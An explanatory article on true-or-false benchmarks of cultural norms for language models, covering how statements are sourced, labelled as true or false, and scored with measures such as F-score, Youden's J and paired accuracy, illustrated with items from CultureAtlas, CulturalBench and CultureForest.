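# True-or-false benchmarks of cultural norms for language models: how the statements are made, labelled and scored

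## What is a true-or-false test of cultural norms?

A true-or-false test of cultural norms measures what a language model knows about the customs of a country or community. (A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it.) The model reads a short statement about a custom and answers "true" or "false", and a script compares its answer with the one the test's designers chose beforehand. Since 2024, several research groups have published such tests, usually as part of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that anyone can use to score and compare models.

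One item from *CulturalBench*, by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), gives the model the question "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", followed by a candidate answer, "Tissue". It ends with "Is this answer true or false for this question?" and an instruction to choose one of the two words. The correct reply is "True", because Singaporeans do hold seats with a packet of tissues. The model also gets the same question three more times, each with a different candidate answer.

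Other designers drop the question and show a statement on its own. In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of these statements from Wikipedia and named the collection CultureAtlas. According to one of the true statements, married people in southern China typically give red envelopes to unmarried people at Chinese New Year, and most of the recipients are children. In the paired false statement, which a language model made up, Chinese students give their teachers red envelopes at the end of each school term, with handwritten thank-you notes inside. A reader who has never lived in China would have a hard time telling which custom is real.

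### What counts as a norm

A cultural norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group usually do or ought to do. Psychologists call an expectation about what people usually do a descriptive norm, and an expectation about what they ought to do an injunctive norm. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows the difference with two questions about the same action: "Do people report?" and "Is it right to report?" The answers can differ. For example, everyone in an office may agree that a witness should report a colleague who steals, but also know that hardly anybody would.

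The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes a similar distinction based on what a person believes about other people. According to a summary of her account in a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, requires only the belief that others will act in a certain way. A social norm, such as queuing, also requires the belief that others think one ought to.

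The usual form of a benchmark statement, "In X, people do Y", can report a habit or state a duty. The sentence about red envelopes may mean that married people in southern China tend to hand them out, or that a married person who turns up without any has done something wrong. Both readings are probably true, so the ambiguity does no harm here. It matters more for two customs described in a footnote in *CultureForest* (2026). Muslim communities strictly forbid pork, whereas chopsticks are customary in China but a fork is sometimes fine, for example in a steakhouse. In the standard form, the two customs look alike, as "Muslims do not eat pork" and "Chinese people eat with chopsticks". Some Muslims do eat pork, which counts against the first sentence as a report but not as a rule. A model that answers "true" to both sentences has not shown that it can tell a prohibition from a habit.

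Designers can avoid this by writing the "ought" into the sentence. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, had people write norms as rules of thumb in the form "It is [judgment] [action]", for instance that it is immoral to carry on an affair while married. Designers can also settle the matter in the question they attach to the statement, and here the benchmarks differ a good deal:

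- The Singapore item contains the word "usually", so it is about what people do.
- One part of *CultureForest* describes somebody's behaviour in a scene and ends with "Is the behavior culturally appropriate?", which is about what people ought to do.
- Another part of it has the model decide whether a statement is "generally True or False with respect to common cultural norms" in a country. That wording allows both readings.
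- Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, use yes-or-no questions about whether a norm is "specifically tied" to one country's culture. This is a different question again. The ban on torture holds in Japan, but it holds everywhere else too, so the correct answer for Japan is "No".

A model's score may depend on whether a benchmark uses descriptive or injunctive sentences. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that models predicted what people do better than what people think ought to happen, at least among people who know each other. If that carries over to cultural norms, models will score higher on descriptive sentences than on injunctive ones.

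Benchmark designers define cultural norms loosely. Liu and colleagues quote a distinction between norms, the rules that govern behaviour, and values, the beliefs and goals that people rank by importance, but say they mostly ignore it. *Cultural Compass* (2026) separates norms that people follow because of a law from norms that they follow out of a shared sense of what is acceptable. CultureAtlas mixes the two, since one of its true statements is that people in Barbados drive on the left. Another concerns the grammar of Shanghainese pronouns, which is hard to count as a norm in any of these senses.

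### Positive and negative assertions

The gold label of a statement about a norm is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. A statement is a positive assertion if its gold label is "true" and a negative assertion if it is "false".

A "positive" assertion is one labelled true and a "negative" assertion is one labelled false, regardless of grammar. In CultureAtlas, Fung and colleagues label as true the statement that personal pronouns in Shanghainese "do not distinguish gender or case", so it is a positive assertion despite the "not". They label as false the statement that people in Macao think gifts of money bring luck if the amount includes the number four, which makes it a negative assertion although it has no grammatical negation.

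A test needs both true and false statements. If all 100 statements in a test were true, a model that always answered "true" would score 100%, even if it would also accept invented customs. Its score wouldn't measure what it knows. False statements test whether the model accepts claims it should reject.

### How answers become a score

Some scoring methods reward a model for often answering "true" even when the test includes false statements. The common measures can be illustrated with a test of 100 true and 100 false statements, in which a model accepts (answers "true" to) 80 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones.

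Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The model rightly accepted 80 statements and rightly rejected 40, so it got 120 out of 200, or 60%. Precision is the share of accepted statements that are true, here 80 out of 140, or 57.1%. Recall is the share of true statements that the model accepted, 80%. The F-score combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the lower number:

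F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 66.7%

Youden's J, a 1950 measure long used in diagnostic testing, is the acceptance rate for true statements minus the acceptance rate for false ones. Here it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Guessing gives a J of 0, and a perfect score is 1. A J below 0 means the model accepts a larger share of the false statements than of the true ones.

The table sets this model beside two others.

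| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 true and 60 false statements | 60% | 57.1% | 80% | 66.7% | 0.2 |
| Always answers "true" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 0 |
| Accepts 40 true and 20 false statements | 60% | 66.7% | 40% | 50% | 0.2 |

The first two models have the same F-score, but only one of them has any ability to tell real customs from invented ones. The third model separates true from false exactly as well as the first, but it leans towards "false" as strongly as the first leans towards "true", and its F-score is almost 17 points lower.

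The F-score ignores the false statements that a model correctly rejects, such as the 40 that the first model rejected. That model's F-score is 160 / (160 + 60 + 20), where 160 is twice the number of true statements accepted, 60 is the number of false statements accepted and 20 is the number of true statements rejected. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call this omission "a fatal flaw" in a neighbouring task, choosing which model should grade the output of other models. They simulated 100,000 such choices among three candidate graders. Choosing by F-score picked the best grader 61.7% of the time, while choosing by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, picked it 75.2% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to CultureAtlas, for which Fung and colleagues publish precision, recall and F-score.

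The F-score also depends on the ratio of true to false statements in the test. Suppose the designers add 200 false statements and the first model still accepts 60% of false statements. The model is no better or worse at the task than before, and J stays at 0.2, but its precision falls to 30.8% and its F-score to 44.4%.

Plain accuracy is fine if a test has equal numbers of true and false statements, because it then ranks models in the same order as J. Many tests have unequal numbers. A question in Chiu and colleagues' benchmark normally yields one true statement and three false ones, so a model that always answers "false" would get 75% of those statements right.

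Two stricter measures group statements so that models gain less from guessing. One is paired accuracy, the share of true-false pairs in which the model judges both statements correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that answers at random scores 25%. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 20 countries, uses this measure.

Chiu and colleagues' benchmark uses all-four scoring, which counts a question as correct only if the model correctly judges all four statements made from its options. Random guessing would score 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, on average, and always answering "false" would score zero.

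*CultureForest* uses both ideas. It counts a norm as known only if the model accepts the norm and rejects a contradiction of it, and it applies all-four scoring to its scenes. These scores look low next to ordinary accuracy, and the gap is easy to misread. The model that accepts 80 true and 60 false statements has an ordinary accuracy of 60%, but the same answers could give a paired accuracy anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on how often its mistakes fall in the same pairs. If the mistakes fall independently, the expected paired accuracy is 32%.

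### Why designers choose the format

True-or-false tests are attractive partly because most models can answer them with very little text. Chiu and colleagues cap each answer at two tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for most models, so a full run of their 6,784 statements produces fewer than 14,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. The cap does not work for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, so the saving is smaller for them.

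Scoring is also automatic, with a script checking whether the word matches the gold label. Free-form answers are much harder to score. For the part where models write their own advice, *CultureForest* needed a separately trained model to decide whether each response satisfied a norm, violated it or did neither. On responses from models left out of its training, this grader agreed with human annotators between 81% and 86% of the time. It did better than the strong general-purpose models it was compared with, but still made an error in at least one judgement out of eight. Scoring a true-or-false test adds almost no errors, although the gold labels themselves can be wrong.

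The format also works with nearly any text that describes customs. Fung and colleagues started from Wikipedia, and *CultureForest* started from an online guide called the Cultural Atlas (not the same as CultureAtlas). Multiple-choice questions also work, since each option can become a statement. This flexibility matters most for small groups. CultureAtlas covers more than 2,500 ethnolinguistic groups and describes finding competent annotators on that scale as "extremely challenging". It derives its labels automatically, citing "scalability advantages".

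Some researchers think the drawbacks outweigh this convenience. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2026), AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues reviewed 20 culture benchmarks and classified both CultureAtlas and CulturalBench as "culture-as-knowledge", meaning that they treat culture as a set of facts to recall. They argue that anthropologists see culture as something people enact and dispute in particular situations. This objection applies especially to true-or-false tests, because each statement needs one correct answer to be scored. Elsetohy and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed answers in their own benchmark allow precise comparisons between languages but do not resemble open conversation.

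Chiu and colleagues also chose this format to stop models from guessing their way through multiple choice. They tested a crude trick on their own multiple-choice questions by ignoring the question and picking the option whose numerical representation in a language model was closest to that of the country's name. This got 40.4% right, compared with 25% for random choice. They argue that judging each option separately makes such tricks much harder to use. That is plausible, since a model can no longer compare the options and pick the one that sounds most Singaporean. But "Singaporeans" and "Tissue" still appear together in the prompt, and a model that has learned only a loose association between the two can still answer "true".

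## How is a description of a norm turned into a true statement?

A positive assertion usually starts as a sentence in an encyclopedia, an entry in an online guide, or a habit that somebody remembers from home. The benchmark's designers have to turn it into one sentence that a model can judge without seeing the source. For CultureAtlas, Fung and colleagues did this almost entirely by machine, using text from Wikipedia. Their sentence about red envelopes in southern China illustrates the process.

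### From a Wikipedia page to a test item

Fung and colleagues began with every country in the world and a list of topics, such as holidays, dining etiquette, dating and marriage, education and polite forms of address. They downloaded the matching Wikipedia pages for each country and the pages up to two links away. Their example route runs from "Chinese culture" to "Chinese Holidays", "Chinese New Year Holiday" and "Red Envelope", which is three links, so the program presumably started at the holidays page. They also took each page in the culture's main language and translated it into English, because it often contains different information from the English version. This gave them 41,000 pages with 907,000 sentences.

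Many of those sentences describe single events. To remove them, the researchers used BART-large-MNLI, a small language model from Facebook, to classify each sentence as a "general assertion" or a "specific fact or instance". They removed a sentence about how many Chinese universities appeared in a 2020 ranking, but kept the red-envelope sentence because it describes something that happens every year.

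About 52% of sentences counted as general assertions. If that share holds for the whole collection, about 470,000 sentences should have survived, but the published count is 127,000. Some other step must have removed the rest. A likely candidate is the step in which the researchers asked a language model whether a sentence was a norm, a belief or ritual, history, politics or a fact.

Next, each sentence has to make sense on its own. Readers can't judge whether "They give them to children" is true unless they know who "they" are and what they give. The researchers replaced unclear pronouns and added missing details from earlier in the same paragraph. The red-envelope sentence needs little of this, since it already includes the place, the festival, the givers and the receivers. One true statement about drinking mate, a herbal tea, opens with "In Argentina culture", which was probably added at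 this step, since a Wikipedia editor is unlikely to have written it.

A language model then filled in fields for each sentence's country, region, ethnicity, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation by answering questions such as "Which country is mentioned or implied in the sentence?" It entered "N/A" for anything missing. For the red-envelope sentence, the country is China and one of the age groups is children. The other fields are harder to fill in. The region field is meant for cities, states and provinces, so southern China doesn't fit. Marital status could be "married" (the givers) or "single" (the receivers), but neither answer records who gives to whom.

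The form doesn't change the wording of the sentence, but the claims about coverage depend on it. The values for ethnicity come from an international list of language codes that includes dead languages. As a result, the ethnolinguistic groups in CultureAtlas include the Hittites (70 entries), whose customs died out well over two thousand years ago, and the Etruscans (69 entries).

Finally, Fung and colleagues kept the sentences that they considered relevant to norm violations, where a newcomer who did not know the custom might break it. Red envelopes qualify because a newly married couple who move from Beijing to Guangzhou may not realise that they should start handing them out. The standard can't have been very strict, since the statement about Shanghainese pronouns was also kept. The researchers drew a random test set of 10,000 from these sentences, but they do not report how many are true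 and how many are false.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | 41,000 | |
| Sentences on those pages | 907,000 | |
| General norms | 127,000 | 14% |
| Relevant to norm violations, with fields filled in | 21,000 | 17% |
| Test set | 10,000 | 48% |

Five human judges checked ten random samples from each step. On average, 49.5% of the original Wikipedia sentences passed, compared with 93.2% of the rewritten ones. An accurate sentence could fail under the guidelines because it had an unclear pronoun or contained nothing specific to a culture, so the 49.5% pass rate does not measure Wikipedia's accuracy about culture. Much of the improvement probably comes from making sentences understandable on their own rather than from correcting false ones.

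The 93.2% is also much less certain than it looks. If nine out of ten sampled sentences pass, the share of good sentences in the whole collection could still be as low as 55%, based on a standard 95% confidence interval. Five judges rating ten sentences would cast 50 votes, each worth two percentage points, so the result could have been 92% or 94% but not 93.2%. Either the sample was different from the one described or some votes are missing. The judges' backgrounds, as far as Fung and colleagues list them, were in the US, China, Korea and India, which qualified them to judge statements about red envelopes but not about how people in Botswana address a chief.

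### Where else can true statements come from?

Wikipedia's main advantage is its broad coverage, but that coverage is very uneven. CultureAtlas has 42,400 sentences about particular regions within the United States, 300 about regions within Bhutan and none about regions within Jamaica or Iceland. An encyclopedia also favours festivals, costumes and languages over small habits that people rarely think to write down. Chiu and colleagues object that developers train language models on the same web pages. A model may therefore recognise a true statement as familiar text without knowing much about the custom.

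The Cultural Atlas, the online guide behind *CultureForest*, is already closer to a list of norms. Its descriptions draw on members of each community and on academic review. *CultureForest* splits them into single norms and labels each with a country, a domain and a topic. One norm for Afghanistan, under "Business Culture" and "Meetings", reads "Bargaining is an acceptable and common way of negotiating." This kind of source tends to cover etiquette that an outsider would need, and its text is cleaner than Wikipedia's. But the labels don't include region, religion or ethnic group, so Pashtuns and Hazaras get the same Afghan norms.

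People who grew up in a place can describe norms that guides don't mention. Chiu and colleagues asked such people to describe situations from their own lives, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving seats with tissues, and an AI helper turned each one into a multiple-choice question. The drawback is that the test depends on who takes part and what they think of. Food is the subject of 38.9% of the questions about Italy, while religion is the most common subject for Israel, at 23.8%. The annotators were also young, with about 98% of those in North Africa and 92% of those in South Asia under 40. Customs that mostly concern older people, such as arranging a funeral, are probably under-represented.

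Liang and colleagues also surveyed native residents, but asked for behaviour that outsiders might not know is acceptable or unacceptable, which elicits distinctive customs and leaves out those that a country shares with its neighbours. They then added norms from existing collections. Of the resulting 2,348 culture-specific norms, 388 are for Indonesia and 202 for Russia, but only three are for Australia and two for Serbia, so an average over all of them depends far more on Indonesia than on Serbia.

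None of these sources has the same questions for every country. Elsetohy and colleagues get closer with 100 templates, which are questions with blanks. In one, the question is how many of four listed gifts would be suitable at the wedding of a friend of a given nationality. A native speaker fills in the blanks and writes the correct answer and three distractors. The positive assertion is a statement version of the template with the correct answer inserted.

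The guidelines told annotators to avoid both stereotypes and obscure trivia, and to skip any template that made no sense for their culture. They can't have skipped many, because 20 countries and 100 templates allow at most 2,000 completed questions and the benchmark has 1,977. The templates may suit most cultures, but the annotators also earned $9 for every ten templates they completed, which gave them little reason to skip one. Templates make countries easier to compare, but they miss any custom that the template writers did not think of. Some templates have nothing to do with norms, such as one about the areas of provinces.

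Language models can also supply norms. In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate more than half a million statements about customs, then merged near-duplicates, leaving about 167,000. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated statements for five countries with GPT-4o and had native speakers rate them. For England, the raters considered 96.6% of the statements correct but only 40% specific to the culture. For Egypt, when the model wrote in Arabic, the figures were 82.8% and 13.4%. So a model can produce many statements that are true but not specific to any culture. Using such statements in a benchmark would also be circular, because a model would score well by agreeing with another model.

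### What makes a statement true or false at all?

A sentence can be well sourced and still be impossible to label as true or false. It has a clear answer only if it makes one claim about a named group and gives some idea of how often the custom holds.

Many sentences make two claims. The CultureAtlas statement about driving on the left in Barbados adds that the reason is the island's history as a British colony. The statement's gold label is "true", but Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model, rejected it. Nobody can tell from the answer whether the model was wrong about the driving or doubted the history. Even the Afghan norm about bargaining makes two claims, since "acceptable" is about what people ought to do and "common" is about what they do.

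Nguyen and colleagues tried to deal with this by dropping any statement with more than one sentence or more than 25 words. This rule removes the Barbados statement, which has 29 words. It would not remove the one about red envelopes, which has 24 words and claims both that married people give to unmarried people and that most of the receivers are children.

Tonga and colleagues criticise CultureAtlas and similar collections for treating culture as isolated facts. Many customs are sequences, such as the steps from proposal to wedding in Indonesia, and splitting them into separate true statements loses the order. The criticism is fair, but a sequence of eight steps would make a poor true-or-false item. One wrong step would make the whole item false, and the model's answer would not show which step it was based on.

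The group a statement describes matters because a custom can be true of one population and false of a larger one that contains it. Chiu and colleagues found that people in England could not answer questions about Welsh customs, although both live in the United Kingdom, so they sent such questions to people in Wales instead. Nguyen and colleagues removed statements about groups such as "Some parts of Asia" using a list of words like "some", "other" and "various". This catches the obvious cases but misses "Western countries", which has 5,788 statements in their collection, more than Japan.

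A statement that names a group can also be ambiguous about whether other groups share the norm. Liang and colleagues use the rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as an example of a Chinese norm, but Japanese people follow it too. A statement that calls the rule a Chinese custom is therefore true if it means that people in China follow it, but false if it means that only they do.

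Frequency is the part that designers most often leave vague. Suppose that 80% of people in one region follow a custom and that the region has 30% of the country's population. Elsewhere, 20% of people follow it. The national share is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%. If "typically" means "more than half the time", the truth of a statement depends on both its frequency word and its group:

| Wording | About the region (80%) | About the country (38%) |
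|---|---|---|
| "Some people do this" | True | True |
| "People typically do this" | True | False |
| "People do this" | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |
| "People always do this" | False | False |

The third row shows the usual form of a benchmark sentence, which linguists call a generic. People are used to accepting generics that have exceptions. For example, "ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although only female ducks do. But a reader may also take a generic as a strict rule.

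The red-envelope sentence has the same weak points. With "typically", it remains true even if an uncle in Guangzhou never gives envelopes. Without the word, a careful reader could reject it because of that exception, and with "always" it is false. Widening "southern China" to "China" causes a different problem. In the north, the custom depends on age, not marriage, so an unmarried 35-year-old in Beijing would not normally expect an envelope. Fung and colleagues contrast Beijing and Shanghai with Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong on this custom. If a rewriting program changed the region to the country, to shorten the sentence or match a country field, it would make a true statement false, and the gold label would then be wrong.

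Not every frequency word helps. "Usually" allows more than one right answer. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a question about which utensil Chinese people usually use, where chopsticks are the obvious answer but people also use spoons every day. "May" is worse. The CultureAtlas statement that people in Bhutan "may" wear patterned silk on special occasions is true if only a handful of them do. It would also be true of almost any other country, so a model needs to know very little about Bhutan to accept it.

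Precise wording seems to make a test harder as well as fairer. Fung and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and found an F-score of 22.1% on statements about a region within a country and 35.0% on more general ones. On statements that apply only to people of a certain marital status, the model scored 13.7%, against 33.6% on the rest. F-scores from different sets of statements are not strictly comparable, because the ratio of true to false may differ. Still, a designer who drops such details to simplify a sentence may be removing the detail that the model gets wrong.

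## How are the false statements made?

True statements about customs come from guides, encyclopedias and people's memories. Designers have to make the false statements themselves, because nobody records customs that don't exist. They use five main methods. The table applies each method to the norm that married people in southern China give red envelopes to unmarried people at Chinese New Year. The invented custom comes from Fung and colleagues, and the other rows are illustrations.

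| Method | What the model has to reject |
|---|---|
| Contradict the norm | At Chinese New Year in southern China, married people typically give no red envelopes to unmarried people. |
| Invent another custom | Chinese students give their teachers red envelopes with thank-you notes at the end of each school term. |
| Use a wrong answer | Who typically gives out red envelopes at Chinese New Year in southern China? Schoolchildren. |
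| Change the place | At New Year in Japan, married people typically give red envelopes to unmarried people. |
| Describe someone who breaks the norm | A newly married couple in Guangzhou visit their unmarried cousins at New Year and bring good wishes but no envelopes. |

False statements that test cultural knowledge are harder to write than obviously false ones. A model can reject "Married people in southern China give red envelopes to volcanoes", for example, without any knowledge of China. Safavi, Zhu and Koutra (2020) dealt with the same problem in *NegatER*, a method for finding false statements to add to databases of everyday knowledge. It was designed to find statements that are grammatical, coherent and informative.

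The volcano sentence is grammatical but not coherent, because its parts don't belong together. In a test of norms, a false statement is informative if somebody who doesn't know the custom could believe it. Language models now write most of these sentences, so grammar is rarely a problem. The methods differ more in how informative their statements are and how safely we can assume those statements are false.

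### Contradicting the norm

*CultureForest* uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write statements that contradict norms. Each prompt contains one norm and instructions to make a minimal edit, so that the new statement "must be false if the original is true" and is clear enough for a true-or-false test. The benchmark uses these pairs of original and edited statements only for a side check of a model's existing knowledge of each norm. Its main questions use descriptions of behaviour.

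With this method, nobody has to research the false statement separately. If the source is right about red envelopes, a statement that contradicts it must be false. But if the source is wrong or out of date, both statements may have the wrong label, and a well-informed model would then be marked wrong on both.

How much a contradiction tests a model depends on which words change. The version in the table simply denies the norm, so a model needs only a loose association between red envelopes and Chinese New Year to reject it. A more informative contradiction would say that married people give envelopes to unmarried children but not to unmarried adults. This also conflicts with the norm, but it would sound natural to somebody from Beijing, where the custom depends on age.

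Swapping the two groups, so that unmarried people give envelopes to married people, does not strictly contradict the original statement because both groups could give envelopes to each other, even if it appears to be a contradiction. The swapped sentence may well be false, but establishing that requires knowledge of southern China.

Long norms cause a different problem, because a minimal edit could make just one of their claims false. One of the Afghan norms in *CultureForest*, on physical contact, is six sentences long and covers handshakes, male friends who hold hands in public, and mothers who hold their sons' hands to cross a road. If a model misses a single error in such a paragraph, it may still know most of what the paragraph describes.

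### Inventing another custom

For CultureAtlas, Fung and colleagues gave a language model a true statement and asked it to "come up with norms that are not true" on the same topic. They then ran automatic checks, including one in which GPT-4 removed statements it classified as absurd, since these would test very little.

In the red-envelope example, the model kept the envelopes but dropped nearly everything else, including New Year, marriage and the south. The new statement doesn't conflict with the original, because Chinese people could easily have both customs. The two statements also test separate pieces of knowledge, since a model being tested could correctly identify who gives envelopes to whom at New Year but not whether students give them to teachers.

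The example from Bhutan has the same structure. The true statement is about wearing patterned silk on special occasions, and the invented one describes "Khyenkhor Robes", woven with threads that carry the blessings of Buddhist monks. To reject the invented statement, a model has to decide that a garment it has probably never come across doesn't exist, which is harder than judging whether Bhutanese people wear silk. The item also penalises "I don't know", a sensible answer that a person who had never heard of the robes would probably give.

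The open-ended prompt produced very different kinds of falsehood. Fung and colleagues print several in their analysis of errors:

- **A reversal.** Speakers of Rioplatense Spanish, the variety of Argentina and Uruguay, use "vos" with strangers and authority figures and find it impolite among friends. In reality it is the familiar form.
- **An exaggeration.** American protocol requires the flag on all buildings, public and private.
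- **A false reason.** North and South Korea have different vocabulary standards because they consider their languages unrelated. The first half of this is true.
- **A swapped detail.** Indians commonly mix rice with chutney. The corresponding true statement mentions curry.

These statements aren't equally difficult, or equally safe to label false. The one about "vos" is clearly false, but the one about chutney may not be, because plenty of people in India eat rice with chutney. A score on such a mixture doesn't show which kind of falsehood a model can detect.

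False statements can also be worded differently from true ones. The false red-envelope statement has 33 words, compared with 24 for the true one, and ends by explaining that the gift symbolises respect and appreciation. The false Bhutanese statement has 25 words and the true one has 19. Wikipedia's editors wrote the originals, and a language model wrote the false versions in a more ornate style. Two pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds across CultureAtlas. If it does, a model could score well by marking long, ornate statements as false.

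### Using a wrong answer to a question

A multiple-choice question already contains wrong answers, so designers can turn them into false statements with almost no extra work. Chiu and colleagues show the model a question with one option at a time, which turns their 1,696 questions into 6,784 statements. One question, close to the red-envelope norm, asks what Vietnamese grandparents usually give their grandchildren for the Lunar New Year. The options are cards with best wishes, traditional foods and snacks, monetary gifts, and educational materials. A model presumably has to accept monetary gifts and reject the other three.

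An AI helper drafted most of the wrong options. It was asked to write three incorrect answers that would fit a different culture better, such as mainstream American culture. Annotators could then edit the options to mislead a second model. One tip they received was to add an answer that is right in the United States. For example, a question about when young Germans start drinking alcohol includes 21 as an option.

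False statements that describe American habits help identify a model that treats those habits as universal. But other models can guess the answer by marking anything that sounds American as false. For this reason, Elsetohy and colleagues told their annotators to write distractors that are plausible "within the same cultural sphere". In a question about southern China, a wrong answer should be something that people there might do.

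The most common problem with turning multiple-choice options into false statements is that a wrong option may still be true, since it only has to be a worse answer than the right one. For example, a question might ask who typically gives out red envelopes at Chinese New Year in southern China, with the options "married couples", "schoolchildren", "employers" and "grandparents". The best answer is "married couples". Judged separately, "employers" is also true, since many bosses in Guangdong hand envelopes to their staff after the holiday, and so is "grandparents", since most of them are or have been married. Only "schoolchildren" makes a good false statement.

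Some published questions appear to have this fault. Chiu and colleagues ask what South Africans like to do to relax in both summer and winter. The options include "Going for a braai" and "Hosting a backyard barbecue", although a braai is a barbecue. A test-taker who sees both options can guess that the local word is the expected answer, but a model shown only the barbecue option could reasonably answer "true".

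Another tip was to negate the question. In one negated question, the model has to pick the gesture that is not a usual sign of respect towards grandparents in Morocco. The options are kissing their hands, kissing their foreheads, hugging them and bowing to them. Bowing is presumably the correct answer. In the true-or-false version, the three genuine customs become false answers. A model that knows the customs can still fail by overlooking the word "not", so the item partly tests careful reading.

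Elsetohy and colleagues use only one of the three distractors. They put a "carefully chosen" one into the same statement form that they use for the correct answer. For the red-envelope norm, the result could be this pair:

- At Chinese New Year in southern China, *married couples* typically give red envelopes to unmarried people.
- At Chinese New Year in southern China, *schoolchildren* typically give red envelopes to unmarried people.

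The two sentences differ only in the giver, so neither length nor style shows which is true, which is an advantage over invented customs. Filling in blanks causes grammatical errors, such as "1 foods", and the researchers corrected these in the English text with GPT-5.2. They left the other languages as the annotators wrote them.

The method works less well with questions that ask for a count, such as the one about suitable wedding gifts, where the false statement gives the wrong number. Suppose two of the four gifts are suitable, and a model wrongly rejects one of these and wrongly accepts one of the others. It still counts two, so it judges both the true and the false statement correctly despite being wrong about half the gifts.

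### Changing the place

Changing the country named in a true statement about a custom can make the statement false. Liang and colleagues do this in two ways. In one part of their benchmark, the model gets a separate yes-or-no question about each of four countries: the norm's source country, another country from the same group of cultures (such as East Asia), and two from other groups. The correct answer is "yes" only for the source country.

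In another part, GPT-5.5 writes two false statements from each of the 2,348 culture-specific norms. One attributes the norm to a different country in the same group, and the other presents it as an obligation for everyone. For example, the Chinese norm that married people give red envelopes at New Year could be attributed to Japan, where adults give children money at New Year whether or not they are married. The other statement would claim that married people everywhere ought to give red envelopes at New Year.

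The statement about Japan is much more informative than the one about the whole world. Liang and colleagues chose neighbouring countries because mix-ups between similar cultures are harder to notice. A distant country could also make the statement incoherent. In a statement that Finns give red envelopes to the unmarried at Chinese New Year, the name of the festival is enough to raise suspicion.

Moving a norm to a neighbouring country may not make the statement false, because neighbours are the countries most likely to share a custom. If the red-envelope norm is moved from southern China to Singapore, the statement is still largely true, because Chinese Singaporeans follow the same rule. Moving it to Beijing would be safer, since the northern custom is known to differ. A designer needs evidence about the second place as well as the first, but a guide to Chinese customs rarely lists the countries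 that don't have them.

GPT-5.5 also writes 975 statements that present a universal norm, such as the ban on torture, as if it belonged to one culture. Such a statement may be false only in implying that the norm is unique to that culture, so a model may agree with it because the norm does hold there.

### Describing someone who breaks the norm

Designers can also leave the norm unstated and describe a person who breaks it. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) did this in *NormAd*, a collection of about 2,600 short stories about everyday situations in different countries. The model decides whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable. If the character breaks the local norm, the gold label is "No". (The stories also have a third label, for cases where the norm doesn't settle the matter.)

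The newly married couple in Guangzhou who arrive without envelopes would make a typical "No" story. The story is false only in implying that their behaviour is acceptable, since a couple could certainly arrive without envelopes. This makes the item clearly injunctive, and it resembles situations in which people need to know the norm. The model has to recall the rule and recognise that it applies to this couple, so the designer can't tell from a wrong answer which step failed.

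*CultureForest* uses a more controlled version. Each question combines three norms with the same country, domain and topic. GPT-4.1 writes a scene and four ways for a character to behave, according to this plan:

| Behaviour | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Norm 3 | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breaks | Follows | Follows | False |
| B | Follows | Breaks | Follows | False |
| C | Follows | Follows | Breaks | False |
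| D | Follows | Follows | Follows | True |

In one scene, a young Afghan man wants to greet his female cousin at an engagement party in Kabul. In behaviour A, he offers his left hand, which Afghans regard as unclean. In B, he shakes her hand with his right hand but also touches her shoulder, and in C he winks at her. In D, the correct behaviour, he places his right hand on his chest and greets her from a comfortable distance. Each wrong behaviour contains one mistake, so if a model accepts that behaviour, the designers know which norm it missed.

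This plan is easier to carry out with norms that are independent of each other. The red-envelope norm, for example, could be grouped with two others, that people hand over an envelope with both hands and that they avoid amounts containing the number four. For A, the obvious mistake is to give no envelope, but then the couple can't follow the other two norms. They have to break the first norm only partly, for example by giving envelopes to the children but not to an unmarried adult cousin.

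After the first draft, further prompts make the question harder. They add irrelevant details to the scene, turn vague descriptions into actions, remove words such as "rude" and give the character a well-meant reason for each mistake. These reasons make the wrong behaviours more believable and hence more informative, but a reader could use their wording to find the right answer without knowing how Afghans greet each other. The man who winks believes that it "conveys warmth and familiarity", and the man who touches his cousin's shoulder assumes that this is suitable, whereas the man in D acts to make sure that his gesture is "consistent with cultural expectations".

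Some norms are almost impossible to break. One Ukrainian norm is that there is "no particular custom" about whom to greet first. A designer can easily contradict this by writing that there is a custom, but behaviour that breaks the norm is much harder to imagine. In the published example, Maksym asks his friends at a café whether they should greet people in a particular order. This counts as breaking the norm in the plan, although it is hard to see how a question could do that.

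DeepSeek-V3.2 classified Maksym's behaviour as inappropriate, which matched the gold label. The reasons it gave were his question about the order and his giving his name to somebody he had met before, but the second breaks none of the three norms. A model can thus get credit for rejecting a scene even if some or all of its reasons are not ones the designers intended.

### Which methods give equal numbers of true and false statements?

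How designers make the false statements directly affects whether each true statement has a matching false one, which paired accuracy requires, and whether the test has equal numbers of true and false statements. A test can have equal numbers without having pairs, for example if it mixes 5,000 true statements with 5,000 unrelated false ones.

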